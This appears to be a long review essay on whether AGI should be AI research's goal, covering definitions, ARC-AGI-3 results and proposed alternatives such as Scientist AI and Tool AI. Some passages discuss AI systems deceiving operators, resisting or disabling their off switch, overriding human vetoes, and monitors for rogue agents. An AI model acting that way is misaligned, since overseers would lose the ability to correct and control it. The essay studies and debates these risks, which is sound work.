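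*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does specify the tasks. It counts a system as AGI if it has at least the range of mental abilities of a well-educated adult and uses them at least as well. To make this testable, Hendrycks and colleagues used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades by analysing which mental tests people tend to do well or badly on together. They chose ten of the broad abilities into which the theory divides intelligence, gave each a weight of 10%, and set tasks for each. A score of 100% means AGI.

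| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
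| Total | 27% | 57% |

Both models scored zero at storing new long-term memories. Developers partly hide this weakness by letting a model read very long documents at once, which Hendrycks and colleagues compare to relying on working memory because nothing else is available. They warn that the total score can mislead, since a model could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia. They acknowledge that other weightings would be reasonable, that the tests are in English, and that graders could disagree on scores. Their definition is still far more precise than anything in a company charter. The paper's 33 authors include Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, so people with different views of AI can apparently agree on what AGI should mean.

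AGI is hard to aim for because its definition changes every year or so. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) calls the levels a "first step", says that existing efforts still miss much of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people, and offers another framework.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested how much the choice of definition matters. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he applied five kinds of definition to the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only a definition based purely on task performance supported the claim. The levels, the ten-ability test and Chollet's learning-based definition did not, and the economic definition was inconclusive without data on how far machines had replaced workers. He concludes that the definitions measure different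 quantities. However, he did all the scoring himself, and his results can also be read as partial agreement, since three quite different definitions led to the conclusion that AGI had not arrived.

### Three reasons for rejecting the reply

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give three reasons why a better definition would not be enough, and the reasons are of uneven quality.

The critics first say that keeping AGI as the north star conflicts with their call for specific and varied goals. The point about specificity no longer works very well, because Hendrycks and colleagues list particular tasks, down to telling whether two nonsense words rhyme, and few goals proposed for AI are that specific. The point about variety still holds, because defining a goal well doesn't add variety. But anyone who wants AGI as the north star wants it partly because it is a single goal, so this objection assumes the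 point in dispute. The critics cite research in which varied approaches helped groups solve problems, but they also accept that strong agreement on one goal can be crucial, for instance in responding to climate change. It is an open question which case AI resembles more.

Their next reason is hype. They say that however carefully researchers define AGI, the cultural associations of "general" and "intelligence" let people project utopias and dystopias onto it and ask for more money and power. This seems to be the best of the three reasons. Readers, including experts, do miss careful definitions. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) states that Morris and colleagues rated current systems as competent narrow AI and denied them any level of AGI, but they had called ChatGPT and its rivals "Emerging AGI". Still, the objection is mostly to a word, and dropping it would only help if nothing equally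 exciting replaced it. When several company heads stopped saying "AGI" in 2024 and 2025, some of them switched to "superintelligence", which attracts at least as much hype.

Finally, they say that if the field must have one overarching goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings. This is a weak reason to reject AGI, because a person can hold both goals at once. OpenAI's mission, for example, is for AGI to benefit all of humanity. "Benefit" is also at least as contested as "intelligence", so the proposed goal would create the same illusion of consensus. They partly anticipate this objection by asking for democratic ways to settle what counts as a benefit. They are also right that there are established methods for checking whether a product helps the people who use it. That is a good argument for evaluating AI systems by their usefulness, but a developer could do so while still pursuing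 AGI.

The reply therefore answers more of the objections than the critics concede. A definition like the ten-ability test largely resolves the complaints about vagueness and partly resolves those about bad science. It does little to reduce hype and does not address who gets to choose the goal.

### The argument from danger

Other people want the field to drop AGI as a goal because researchers might achieve it. They argue that AGI could lead to a catastrophe that developers do not know how to prevent, and that giving up the goal would make such a catastrophe less likely.

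The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is the usual reference. According to Klotz's summary in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026), Bostrom argues that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose aims differ from those its makers intended, could threaten humanity's existence. Morris and colleagues expect most such concerns to arise at levels 4 and 5, where a system that outperforms its operators at a broad range of tasks might deceive them to reach a badly specified goal.

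This argument requires at least a real chance that AGI is feasible. Some critics of the goal doubt that it is. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote one who calls AGI "a meaningless concept, an emperor with no clothes". If that is right, nobody can build AGI or needs to fear it, so a critic can't confidently claim both that AGI is meaningless and that it will kill everyone.

A critic who is unsure whether AGI is feasible can still combine the two worries. Pursuing AGI is dangerous if it is feasible and wasteful if it isn't, so the field should stop either way. The argument is valid, but each premise needs its own support. The first fails if developers can make AGI safe enough to be worth the risk. The second fails if pursuing an impossible goal produces useful things along the way, as AI research arguably has since 1956.

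The two lines of criticism also lead to different recommendations. A company could satisfy most of the complaints about vagueness by replacing "AGI" with ten precise targets, one for each ability in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. If it hit all ten, it would have built the machine that worries Bostrom, or something close to it. Clearer language would not address the concerns of people who fear what companies are building, and it could even make AGI easier to build.

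Dropping AGI as the field's goal would not remove every danger from advanced AI. Hendrycks and colleagues describe "Pandemic AI", which can engineer and produce new pathogens, and "Cyberwarfare AI", which can run sophisticated attacks on infrastructure. They think some of these dangerous types could arrive before AGI. A field that pursued powerful special-purpose tools instead of general intelligence might still produce both.

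### Is general intelligence worth having?

Klotz, of the Hochschule der Medien in Stuttgart, questions the reason people want artificial general intelligence. They assume that general intelligence is extremely valuable because it seems to have worked so well for humans, but he thinks the evolutionary record does not support such confidence.

Klotz questions whether general intelligence helps a species survive. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, while horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years, roughly 1,500 times as long, without anything like general intelligence. The animals that survived the asteroid impact that wiped out most dinosaurs tended to be small, burrow or live in water, and eat many kinds of food. Palaeontologists do not list intelligence among the traits that helped them. Klotz also cites a study which found that larger-brained mammals are at greater risk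 of extinction because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters. He describes an "existential risk paradox" in which general intelligence may be the only survival strategy that produces threats to the species using it, such as nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. If so, even an AGI with good aims could have the same problem, because its power to change the world might exceed its ability to predict the results.

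This is a fairly weak argument about AI. Most people who want AGI hope for things like new medicines, and how long a lineage survives has little to do with that. The comparison is also biased, since horseshoe crabs are a group of species and *Homo sapiens* is one. Klotz admits a further bias, which is that the ancient lineages alive today are the ones that happened not to die out. And the drawbacks of large brains in mammals, such as the demands of pregnancy, don't apply to computers.

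He thinks the best objection is that an intelligent species can prevent its own extinction, for example by deflecting an asteroid, while a horseshoe crab cannot. He replies that no species has yet done this and that humans seem to create new dangers faster than they learn to control them. He may well be right, but this reply mostly repeats the argument from danger without relying on misalignment, and it also depends on AGI being feasible. He asks people who fund or build AGI to explain why it would be valuable and show that they can manage the risks, but he does not call for a ban. His request is reasonable for anyone pursuing such an expensive goal.

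### The case for one ambitious goal

Defenders of AGI can start from the same facts about humans. Klotz himself presents their case generously, calling general intelligence a "meta-capability", an ability that helps in acquiring other abilities. People used it to live in deserts and on tundra, to eradicate smallpox and to invent mathematics, none of which they evolved to do. If a machine had the same flexibility, its developers would not need to start again for each new problem. A field that cares about medicine, energy and education could sensibly put much of its effort into one machine that would help with all of them.

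Supporters of AGI as a goal can also argue that a single ambitious aim attracts talented people. Many researchers would find "build a mind" more exciting than "raise accuracy by two points", and DeepMind and OpenAI both cited general intelligence as their reason for existing. Good data on this are scarce. The nearest evidence comes from the ARC Prize, a competition built around Chollet's tests of how well systems handle unfamiliar problems. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that paper submissions nearly doubled in a year, to 90. That is consistent with the claim, but AI research was growing quickly anyway, and a clear test and a prize might have attracted entrants regardless of any connection to AGI.

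Eryk Salvaggio, another of the sixteen critics, sees the attraction as part of the problem. He told Hendrix that people have to be interested in AGI to start working on it, that those who are interested tend to accept the myths about it, and that the field then rewards them for it. On his account, the goal selects for belief more than talent. A field full of believers might be slow to notice that it was on the wrong track.

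Defenders also argue that a big goal stops researchers from drifting into small problems. This drift was the original complaint of the people who took up the term AGI in the 2000s. A researcher who needs a publication every year has good reason to pick a manageable problem, and if everyone does this, nobody works on what falls between those problems. The ten-ability test illustrates this with a score of zero for long-term memory and nearly full marks for general knowledge. A researcher who wants AGI has to deal with that zero, which someone who only wanted a better question-answering product could ignore for years.

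Small problems are sometimes the better choice, though. AlphaFold only predicts the shapes of proteins, and Morris and colleagues rate it above the best human scientists at that task. Both sides can cite it as support, because it was a narrow system with a precise goal, as the critics recommend, but it came from DeepMind, a company founded to build general intelligence.

Defenders can also point out that the companies that aimed for AGI went on to build some of the most capable general-purpose systems, and that GPT-5 scored more than twice as high as GPT-4 on the ten-ability test only about two years later. People find this part of their case the most persuasive, but it is easy to confuse the effect of the goal with the effect of other things that helped the companies make progress.

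### What the ARC-AGI-3 results show

Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, describes ARC-AGI-3, the third version of the ARC tests, as a set of unfamiliar games. Without instructions, an AI agent has to explore each game, work out its rules and aim, and plan effective actions. The test is meant to be hard to pass by memorising, because Chollet has long complained that ordinary benchmarks can be passed that way.

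In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls, among other things, what the model can remember between steps. With another harness, the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 99.9% for about $19,000. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects, while the adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long sessions. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

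An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% using the standard harness, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, so the fair comparison is with 62.7%. Many people compared it with the 99.9% instead, and TNW admits that its own launch coverage did too. The improvement is still enormous, but the episode also supports the critics' point about hype, since even an exact score can mislead when it is repeated without its explanation.

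These results are strong evidence that general-purpose systems can now learn some unfamiliar tasks quickly, but much weaker evidence that AGI is a good goal. OpenAI committed itself to AGI in 2018, long before it built either model, so the goal alone cannot explain why Astra did so much better than Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of research and "big bets" on pre-training (in which a model learns from a huge body of data), reinforcement learning (in which it learns from rewards) and alignment. A company could use these methods to pursue many different goals.

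The harness, the software surrounding the model, also matters a great deal. TNW reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than with the standard harness at maximum reasoning. Both runs used the same model and had the same goal. Most of the difference came from how well the harness preserved earlier work.

Computing power is the other rival explanation. The field's founders at Dartmouth in 1956 had much the same ambition as OpenAI has now, but their successors made little progress toward it for decades. The big gains in general-purpose systems came after developers had vastly more computing power, so an ambitious goal was clearly not enough on its own. It might still have been necessary, because someone had to decide to spend so much on training general models without knowing whether it would pay off, and belief in AGI may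 have made that decision easier. The goal would then have contributed indirectly, by attracting money for the computing power that produced most of the gains.

The work of small teams further complicates the debate. The best entry in the 2025 ARC competition, which used an earlier version of the test, solved 24% of the private problems, according to Aguilera Briones. *ARC Prize 2025* describes the year's main development as "refinement loops", in which a program repeatedly revises its answer to a single task using feedback. Some teams got competitive results from networks with only 7 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), a tiny number by current standards. These researchers were working on a precise problem with a public score, which is close to what Blili-Hamelin and colleagues ask for, but its creators set it to measure progress towards AGI. The sixteen critics remain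 somewhat sceptical of the ARC tests, which they expect to encourage another chase after top scores.

A cleaner test of the defenders' claim would compare two laboratories with similar budgets, staff and hardware, only one of which aimed for AGI, but no such pair seems to exist. Counting the groups that aimed for general intelligence and failed would also help, since people mostly remember the ones that did well.

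The ARC-AGI-3 results bear more directly on feasibility. They make it harder to dismiss AGI as a fantasy, which helps those who defend it as a goal. But anyone who now thinks AGI is more feasible should also take the argument from danger more seriously, because its first premise is that AGI can be built.

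## Goals proposed in place of AGI

The best evidence that a field has a new guiding goal is that people stop projects because of it. It therefore makes sense to ask which current projects would stop if the field adopted a proposed replacement for AGI. The most important projects to consider are the large training runs in which frontier developers build general-purpose models and teach them to work on their own for hours at a time. A goal that allowed all of those runs to continue might still improve how researchers measure or discuss their work, but it would mostly be a new name for what they already do.

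### Helping people instead of imitating them

In 1995, *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, by Hayes and Ford, argued that AI research should drop the goal of passing Turing's test, because imitating people is as poor an aim for AI as imitating birds was for flight. Early inventors put beaks and feathers on their flying machines, which was sensible while nobody knew how birds flew and any feature might matter. A 1911 textbook on aeroplane design still included flapping wings. Progress came quickly once engineers stopped imitating birds. The Wright brothers treated lift, stability and steering as separate problems and solved them one at a time, using box kites and launch catapults. Aeroplanes can now fly at three times the speed of sound, and aviation is considered a success even though they can't land on a branch as birds do.

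Hayes and Ford also thought the Turing test was a bad measure. A judge who finds no difference between a machine and a person may have asked the wrong questions. A machine either passes or fails, so the test can't show whether researchers are making progress. It also rewards tricks. The program that won the Loebner competition, which used a version of the test, sometimes mistyped a word and then corrected it at human typing speed.

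Hayes and Ford wanted researchers to build machines that amplify human thinking, much as hydraulics amplify human muscle. Such machines could be "useful idiot savants", and the two looked forward to owning several for jobs like mowing the lawn and preparing their taxes.

Hayes and Ford's proposal to abandon the Turing test as a goal would have stopped very little research, even if the field had agreed. They admitted that colleagues would probably not take seriously anyone who named the test as an immediate research goal. Today their proposal would be an argument against chatbots that companies design to pass for human friends, but not against AGI, since a machine can have general intelligence without seeming human.

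They considered the objection that the test spurs progress, as the goal of a moon landing spurred the American space programme. They replied that the test had made AI researchers disown their successes. Customers complained that expert systems, programs that apply specialists' knowledge to one kind of problem, were "brittle" because they worked only on that kind of problem. Few people would make this complaint about any other machine. Engineers were also putting AI techniques into cameras and photocopiers without calling the result AI.

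Language models later gave the defenders of imitation a better argument, because they learn mostly by predicting text that people wrote and are now the most capable general-purpose systems. But Hayes and Ford objected to imitation only as an aim, and they were happy for engineers to use any method that works. Their view of the test is now common. Communications of the ACM's *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test* quotes Sarah Dillon, a Cambridge professor who calls the test irrelevant because language models do little more than predict the next words. Despite the loss of interest in the test, some researchers took up AGI rather than settle for idiot savants.

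### Beneficial machines

Stuart Russell co-wrote the textbook that presented AI as the study of rational agents, but he later concluded that the aim it set for the field was wrong. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he criticised the "standard model", in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it as well as it can. He argued that people nearly always leave something they care about out of the objective, and that the omission matters more as machines become more capable. He proposed that researchers instead build machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences. These machines would start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do.

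The uncertainty is meant to make the machine accept correction. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues showed how in "The Off-Switch Game" (2017). Suppose a machine has a plan whose value to a person is U, and the machine does not know U. It can act at once, which is worth E[U] on average, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or show the person the plan and let them switch it off. A person who knows what they want will allow the plan only if U is positive, so the third option is worth E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than either of the others. If a plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6, for example, the average value is 2 for acting at once and 5 for asking. The machine therefore has a reason not to disable its off switch.

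The main objection is that this reason disappears as the machine learns. A machine that is certain of U gains nothing by asking, and if its picture of human preferences is wrong, it may become certain too early. Russell replies that a machine should start with a very wide range of possible preferences and never be completely sure. That helps, but designers still have the difficult job of making the range wide enough. The argument also assumes that people judge the plan well. If they often veto good plans, even an uncertain machine may do better by ignoring their vetoes.

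Taken strictly, Russell's goal would rule out recommendation systems that simply maximise clicks, one of his own examples, and probably much of the training in which developers reward a model for high scores on mathematics or programming problems. It would not rule out AGI or superintelligence, because Russell wanted to make such machines safe. Developers can also claim to follow him already, since they ask people to compare a model's answers, train a second model to predict those preferences, and then train the first to score well with the second. In that last step, however, they are again training the model to maximise a fixed objective. The most visible adoption of the idea is in the fourth edition of the textbook (2020), where Russell and Norvig no longer assume that a machine knows its objective for certain.

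A much looser version of the goal had already attracted far more support. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, held a conference at Asilomar and published 23 principles. The first is that AI research should aim to create "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". Well over a thousand AI researchers signed the principles, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI.

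It is hard to find a project that any of them gave up because of the principle. DeepMind and OpenAI both continued to pursue AGI. Nobody was aiming at "undirected" intelligence, so following the principle didn't require anyone to stop what they were doing. It may still have made safety research more respectable, which was arguably what its supporters most needed in 2017.

### Many specific goals

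Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who describe the six traps of AGI, want to replace AGI with many specific goals rather than one. Users, experts from other fields, people affected by the results, and the workers who label training data would help choose these goals.

Most of these proposals would not stop any work on AGI. University researchers already pursue hundreds of specific goals, and a company could consult its users and data labellers about a general-purpose model and then train it anyway. The exception is Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' suggestion that the field could spread computing power "more evenly" among different goals and approaches instead of devoting most of it to AGI. The supply of advanced chips in any one year is limited, so an even division would shrink or cancel the largest training runs.

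That would be a drastic change, but they mention it only as an example of how pluralism might work and don't explain who would do the dividing. Companies own a large share of the chips and have little reason to hand them over. Public programmes such as the National AI Research Resource, which gives American researchers access to large computers, add to what universities have without taking anything from companies.

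One could object that some discoveries require scale, so ten laboratories with a tenth of the computers each might all miss what one large laboratory would have found. The critics can answer with the history of deep learning, which most of the field neglected for decades while companies invested heavily in expert systems. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call that investment a "bubble", although Hayes and Ford had counted expert systems as a great success. This history is a good reason to keep pursuing several approaches, which need not cost much. It is a weaker reason to divide resources evenly, because deep learning needed better hardware to succeed.

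### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) offers a single replacement for AGI. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who led AI research at Meta for years, is one of its four authors. The paper defines Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) as a system that can adapt to exceed people at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they cannot. It proposes measuring SAI by how quickly it learns new skills.

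One case against AGI as a goal starts from the claim that human intelligence is not general. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but he would lose to a program that is not especially hard to write. He seems good at chess because other people are so bad at it. Evolution made people good at a narrow set of tasks that mattered for survival, and they do not notice how many tasks fall outside that set.

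Goldfeder and colleagues then argue that a useful goal must be feasible and consistent, and that researchers must be able to measure progress towards it. They find that every definition of AGI they examine fails at least one of these conditions. They list OpenAI's wording twice, once as inconsistent because it covers only valuable work and so is not really general, and once as impossible to assess because the set of tasks to test keeps growing.

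Goldfeder and colleagues argue that true generality is not feasible because of the "No Free Lunch" theorem. Roughly, this theorem is that no learning method beats any other when averaged over every possible problem. The theorem is correct but doesn't prove much about AGI, because nearly all of those problems have no pattern to learn, and nobody wants a machine for them. One model could do well at everything people care about without contradicting the theorem. A more practical argument is that tasks can compete for a model's capacity, so that training on one makes it worse at another. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore expect a system that both predicts how proteins fold and folds laundry to do worse at each task than a specialized system would.

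The definition of SAI does not require developers to stop building all-purpose models, although a literal reading of the call for specialisation would, and that would be an enormous change. A system that can learn to beat people at any human task is about as broad as AGI and has to meet a higher standard. The paper also counts a large model that sends each query to a specialised part of itself as a kind of specialisation, and it does not insist on any one architecture. OpenAI could adopt SAI as its goal without cancelling any training runs, and could cite GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games as progress towards it. SAI is mostly a new name for the same goal, though speed of learning is a better measure of progress than most.

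The paper's technical advice would change more. Goldfeder and colleagues want more work on world models, which simulate how an environment behaves so that a system can plan, and less reliance on models that produce text one small piece, or token, at a time. LeCun has long argued that errors in such models build up. If each token has an independent probability e of being wrong, the probability that n tokens are all right is (1 − e)ⁿ. With one error per thousand tokens on average, an answer of 1,000 tokens is free of errors about 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens almost never is. The argument is weak because it assumes that errors are independent, when a model can notice a mistake and correct it later. LeCun also has a stake in this, because he left Meta to start a company that works on world models. The advice is about methods, so someone could accept all of it and still want AGI.

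Hassabis objected in December 2025 that people are general in the sense that matters, because with enough time, memory and data a brain could learn anything a computer can. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people never have enough of any of these and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both claims can be true, since they use "general" differently. Goldfeder and colleagues answer the complaint that this is a quarrel about words by arguing that words matter a great deal when they define a field's aim. If researchers believe people are general, they may settle for copying people, which is close to what worried Hayes and Ford.

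The proposal has a more serious gap. SAI covers tasks outside the human range only if they have "utility", a term Goldfeder and colleagues leave others to define. Researchers would need a definition before they could use SAI to choose among such tasks. *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* has had press coverage, including The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*, but coverage doesn't mean that it guides funding decisions.

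### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton for work on deep learning, and his colleagues propose building a "Scientist AI" that would be highly intelligent but have as little agency as possible. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI researchers have copied both human intelligence, which lets a system understand the world, and human agency, which lets it change the world to achieve goals. The paper attributes most of the danger of losing control of AI to this combination, since an agent with almost any goal has reason to avoid being switched off and to gain power.

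The system would have a world model that generates theories to explain the available data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. If someone asked whether a drug was safe, the system would estimate the probability that it was and explain why, without trying to bring about any result. Even a forecast can influence events, as when an election prediction changes how people vote. Bengio and colleagues would therefore have the system answer as if it did not exist or could not affect the world.

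They also claim that their system would become safer with more computing power, whereas agents tend to become more dangerous. Training would have a single best solution, the correct probabilities given the data, and more computing power would bring the system closer to it. This is an attractive property, but the system is only a design so far, and nobody has shown that a frontier-scale version would have it.

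Whether any current project would stop depends on how the field used Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues foresee it helping human scientists, acting as a guardrail that checks the actions of other AI agents, and helping researchers build superintelligence more safely. If researchers used it in place of agents, frontier developers would have to end much of their present work, including training models to complete long tasks alone. If they used it only as a guardrail, every agent project could continue, and some would become easier to sell. Even replacing agents with Scientist AI would not rule out superintelligence, since the third use is to help build it.

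This goal has more funders than most of the others. Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, LawZero started with $30 million and more than a dozen researchers, and its backers included the Future of Life Institute. LawZero (2025) announced a grant from the Gates Foundation that August, and the chip-maker NVIDIA donated computing resources in July 2026.

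In September 2026 the Canadian and German governments promised LawZero up to C$300 million. Canada's share is C$150 million and Germany's is €100 million, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. LawZero will use the money to hire researchers, open an office in Berlin and set up its own computing infrastructure in Canada.

This support is real, but it goes to a new project and takes nothing away from the old ones. It also seems to favour the guardrail. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* describes the system as a "babysitter for other AIs". In its announcement, LawZero (2026) lists guardrails for today's frontier models first among the expected uses, ahead of scientific breakthroughs. The order may mean nothing, but it is easier for governments to pay for a monitor than to ask companies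 to stop making the systems it monitors.

A good guardrail might also be very expensive. TRT World reports that Bengio told The Guardian it has to be "at least as smart as" the agent it monitors. He hoped to demonstrate the method on a small scale, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of frontier models. C$300 million is roughly a thousandth, or less, of the hundreds of billions of dollars companies spend on AI each year.

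### Tools without full autonomy

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, has proposed a goal that makes it much clearer what would stop. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) reads "AGI" as autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system can have a high level of any one of these properties. An automatic bidder in an auction is autonomous, a small language model is general, and the Go program AlphaGo was extremely good at one thing. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and riskier, and Aguirre would allow them with careful management. He would rule out systems that combine all three at or above the level of the most capable people, and he wants researchers to build "Tool AI" instead.

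A tool in his sense can still be powerful. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he asks that people make the important decisions themselves, and that any autonomous part of a system come with a guarantee about what it will not do. He means a probability of failure and a reason to believe it, as engineers provide in other safety-critical fields. Ideally, the guarantee would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut the system down. Programmers can already prove such things about short programs, but he acknowledges that doing so for a large AI system is very ambitious.

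If the field adopted this goal, frontier developers would have to stop training general-purpose models to work autonomously at the level of top experts. Aguirre would enforce the limit with legal caps on the computing power used to train and run models. He expects companies to respond by making smaller systems better and more specialised, so researchers working on protein structures or speech recognition could carry on much as before. Adopting the goal would change the direction of work under any of the tests of a changed goal, but no frontier developer appears to have cancelled a training run to comply with it yet.

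Aguirre slightly overstates how new his goal would be. He writes that narrow AI "has never been the true goal of the field", which is hard to reconcile with the textbook's rational agents. Much of academic AI already aims to build tools, and the companies with the largest budgets would have to change the most.

If researchers pursued these goals instead, people would lose some of AGI's benefits or get them later. Aguirre accepts that cures for diseases would take longer, but replies that tools used by human scientists can deliver most of what people want. He adds that people who wait can still build AGI later, whereas a disaster would permanently rule that out. His reply is strong if a disaster is reasonably likely, but weaker for someone who thinks the risk is tiny or who has a disease that AGI might cure in time.

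He thought society could probably manage tools as long as they stayed comparable to the best systems of early 2025. Models have become much more capable since then, so a field that adopted his goal today would have to decide whether to accept current models or return to ones comparable to those earlier systems.

### Why tools tend to become agents

The most important objection to both Scientist AI and Tool AI is that their owners would turn them into agents, because agents are worth more. A company whose program only gives advice still has to pay someone to act on it, and could save those wages if the program acted itself. Aguirre himself describes the potential gain as a large share of the world's roughly $100 trillion in annual economic output. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs" (2016) that agents may even be better at answering questions, since they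 can choose what to look up and which experiments to run.

Turning a tool into an agent can also be easy. Bengio and colleagues explain how someone could do it with a Scientist AI. The user asks what a person should do to achieve some goal, acts on the answer, reports what happened and asks again. A short program could take over the user's part. Something similar has already happened with chatbots, which mostly answered questions when they became popular in 2022. Developers soon connected them to web browsers and let them run code.

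Bengio and colleagues reply to part of this. They argue that researchers can use a system's probabilities to choose the most informative experiment, so science does not need agents trained to pursue goals. To guard against people deliberately converting the system into an agent, they recommend technical guardrails, tight security and laws. They also hope that countries will agree more easily on limits for agents if they can get many of the benefits without them.

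Aguirre responds by proposing to make agents less profitable. Developers of highly autonomous, general and intelligent systems would face strict liability, meaning that they would pay for any harm their systems cause even if they were careful. Makers of more limited systems would have some protection from such claims. A company that had to pay for the damage its agents caused might well prefer to sell tools. Aguirre also thinks governments could enforce the computing caps because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips.

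These are sensible replies, but most of them rely on governments. Researchers who adopted Tool AI as their guiding goal could stop building agents, but they could not stop a customer from adding the short program that turns a tool into an agent. Laws would also have to be worded carefully. Aguirre wants people to be "deeply and centrally involved" in what a system does, but an employee who approves hundreds of its actions an hour without reading them would satisfy a badly written rule.

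## How the wording of a goal steers research and money

Most people who propose a replacement for AGI as a goal assume that researchers would do different work if they described their goal in different words. This is a claim about goal framing, the words and comparisons people use to present a goal, as distinct from the technical work they do under it. Sociologists have good accounts of how framing might steer research and money, but there is much less evidence about how strongly it does. One of the better studies suggests that scientists rarely change direction unless someone pays them a lot.

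### How a promise becomes a requirement

The sociology of expectations, a branch of science studies, examines how beliefs about a technology's future affect its development. Its central idea comes from the Dutch innovation scholar Harro van Lente, who argued in *Promising technology* (1993) that people turn promises into requirements. At first, engineers can choose whether to try a new technology. Once enough firms and governments take the promise seriously, engineers have to deliver it, and firms that ignore it have to explain why.

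Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, describe a cycle that goes roughly like this:

1. Someone promises that a technology will do something valuable, usually in vague terms.
2. People who find the promise credible ask what it would take, and the answers become specific requirements.
3. The requirements justify a budget and a project, which give researchers a "protected space" to work in.
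4. Backers compare the results with the requirements, and the promoters revise the promise.
5. The revised promise leads to new requirements.

After several rounds the promise and the actual work may come closer together, though Borup and Konrad note that this doesn't always happen.

Van Lente and Arie Rip followed this process in their 1998 study of membrane technology, which filters liquids and gases. People in the field kept asking what Shell was planning and what Japan was funding. Firms invested partly because they feared being left behind, and each investment gave other firms a reason to do the same. One interviewee told van Lente that the field must be worth taking seriously because someone from a university was writing its history.

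Sociologists call expectations like these "performative". Nerlich (2017) explains on a University of Nottingham blog that a picture of the future can prompt people to act now, for example by investing, and their actions help bring that future about. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, a 2006 journal editorial by Borup, Brown, van Lente and a colleague, is the usual reference for this approach.

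The pursuit of AGI fits the cycle fairly well. OpenAI promised in 2018 to try to build it. In 2020 some of its researchers reported that language models improved predictably as developers added parameters, data and computing power. The vague promise now implied a specific requirement, a bigger model, which somebody could put a price on. Investors paid for bigger models, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and other technology companies came under pressure to build their own.

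The cycle is easier to recognise afterwards than to predict. Borup and Konrad also describe cycles of hype and disappointment, such as those in biotechnology and information technology, in which expectations suddenly stop coordinating people and sometimes recover later. AI went through something similar in the 1970s. A theory that allows for promises to succeed, collapse and recover is hard to refute, and funders can't use it to decide which promises to believe.

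### Why vague goals attract support

A promise has to interest people before anyone will make it a requirement, and a vague promise can interest more kinds of people than a precise one. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has talked about AGI curing diseases and finding new sources of energy. Sam Altman has said AGI could make many goods much cheaper. Security analysts have warned of an arms race over AGI between the United States and China. A biologist, an investor and a defence official could therefore all support the same laboratory without agreeing on the laboratory's purpose.

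Vagueness also helps a goal survive failure. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) gives insulin as an example of a narrowly defined technology. People can see fairly clearly whether it works, so its promoters would find it hard to recover from a failure. Promoters of a general-purpose machine can instead point to another use or name a later date.

Belsunces Gonçalves calls the result "deep hype": long-term overpromising about a transformation of civilisation, with so much left uncertain that hardly anyone can check the promises now. Ordinary hype, by contrast, is a burst of excitement about a product, and it fades if the product disappoints. He lists nine kinds of uncertainty in deep hype. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it will make money. The other five concern its effects on government,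 the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics.

In his account, venture capitalists keep this going. They make money by betting early on things that do not exist yet, so they encourage founders to promise a lot. The promises attract investment, which other people take as a sign that the promises are sound. Warnings can have the same effect, because a machine that might end humanity sounds at least as important as one that might cure cancer.

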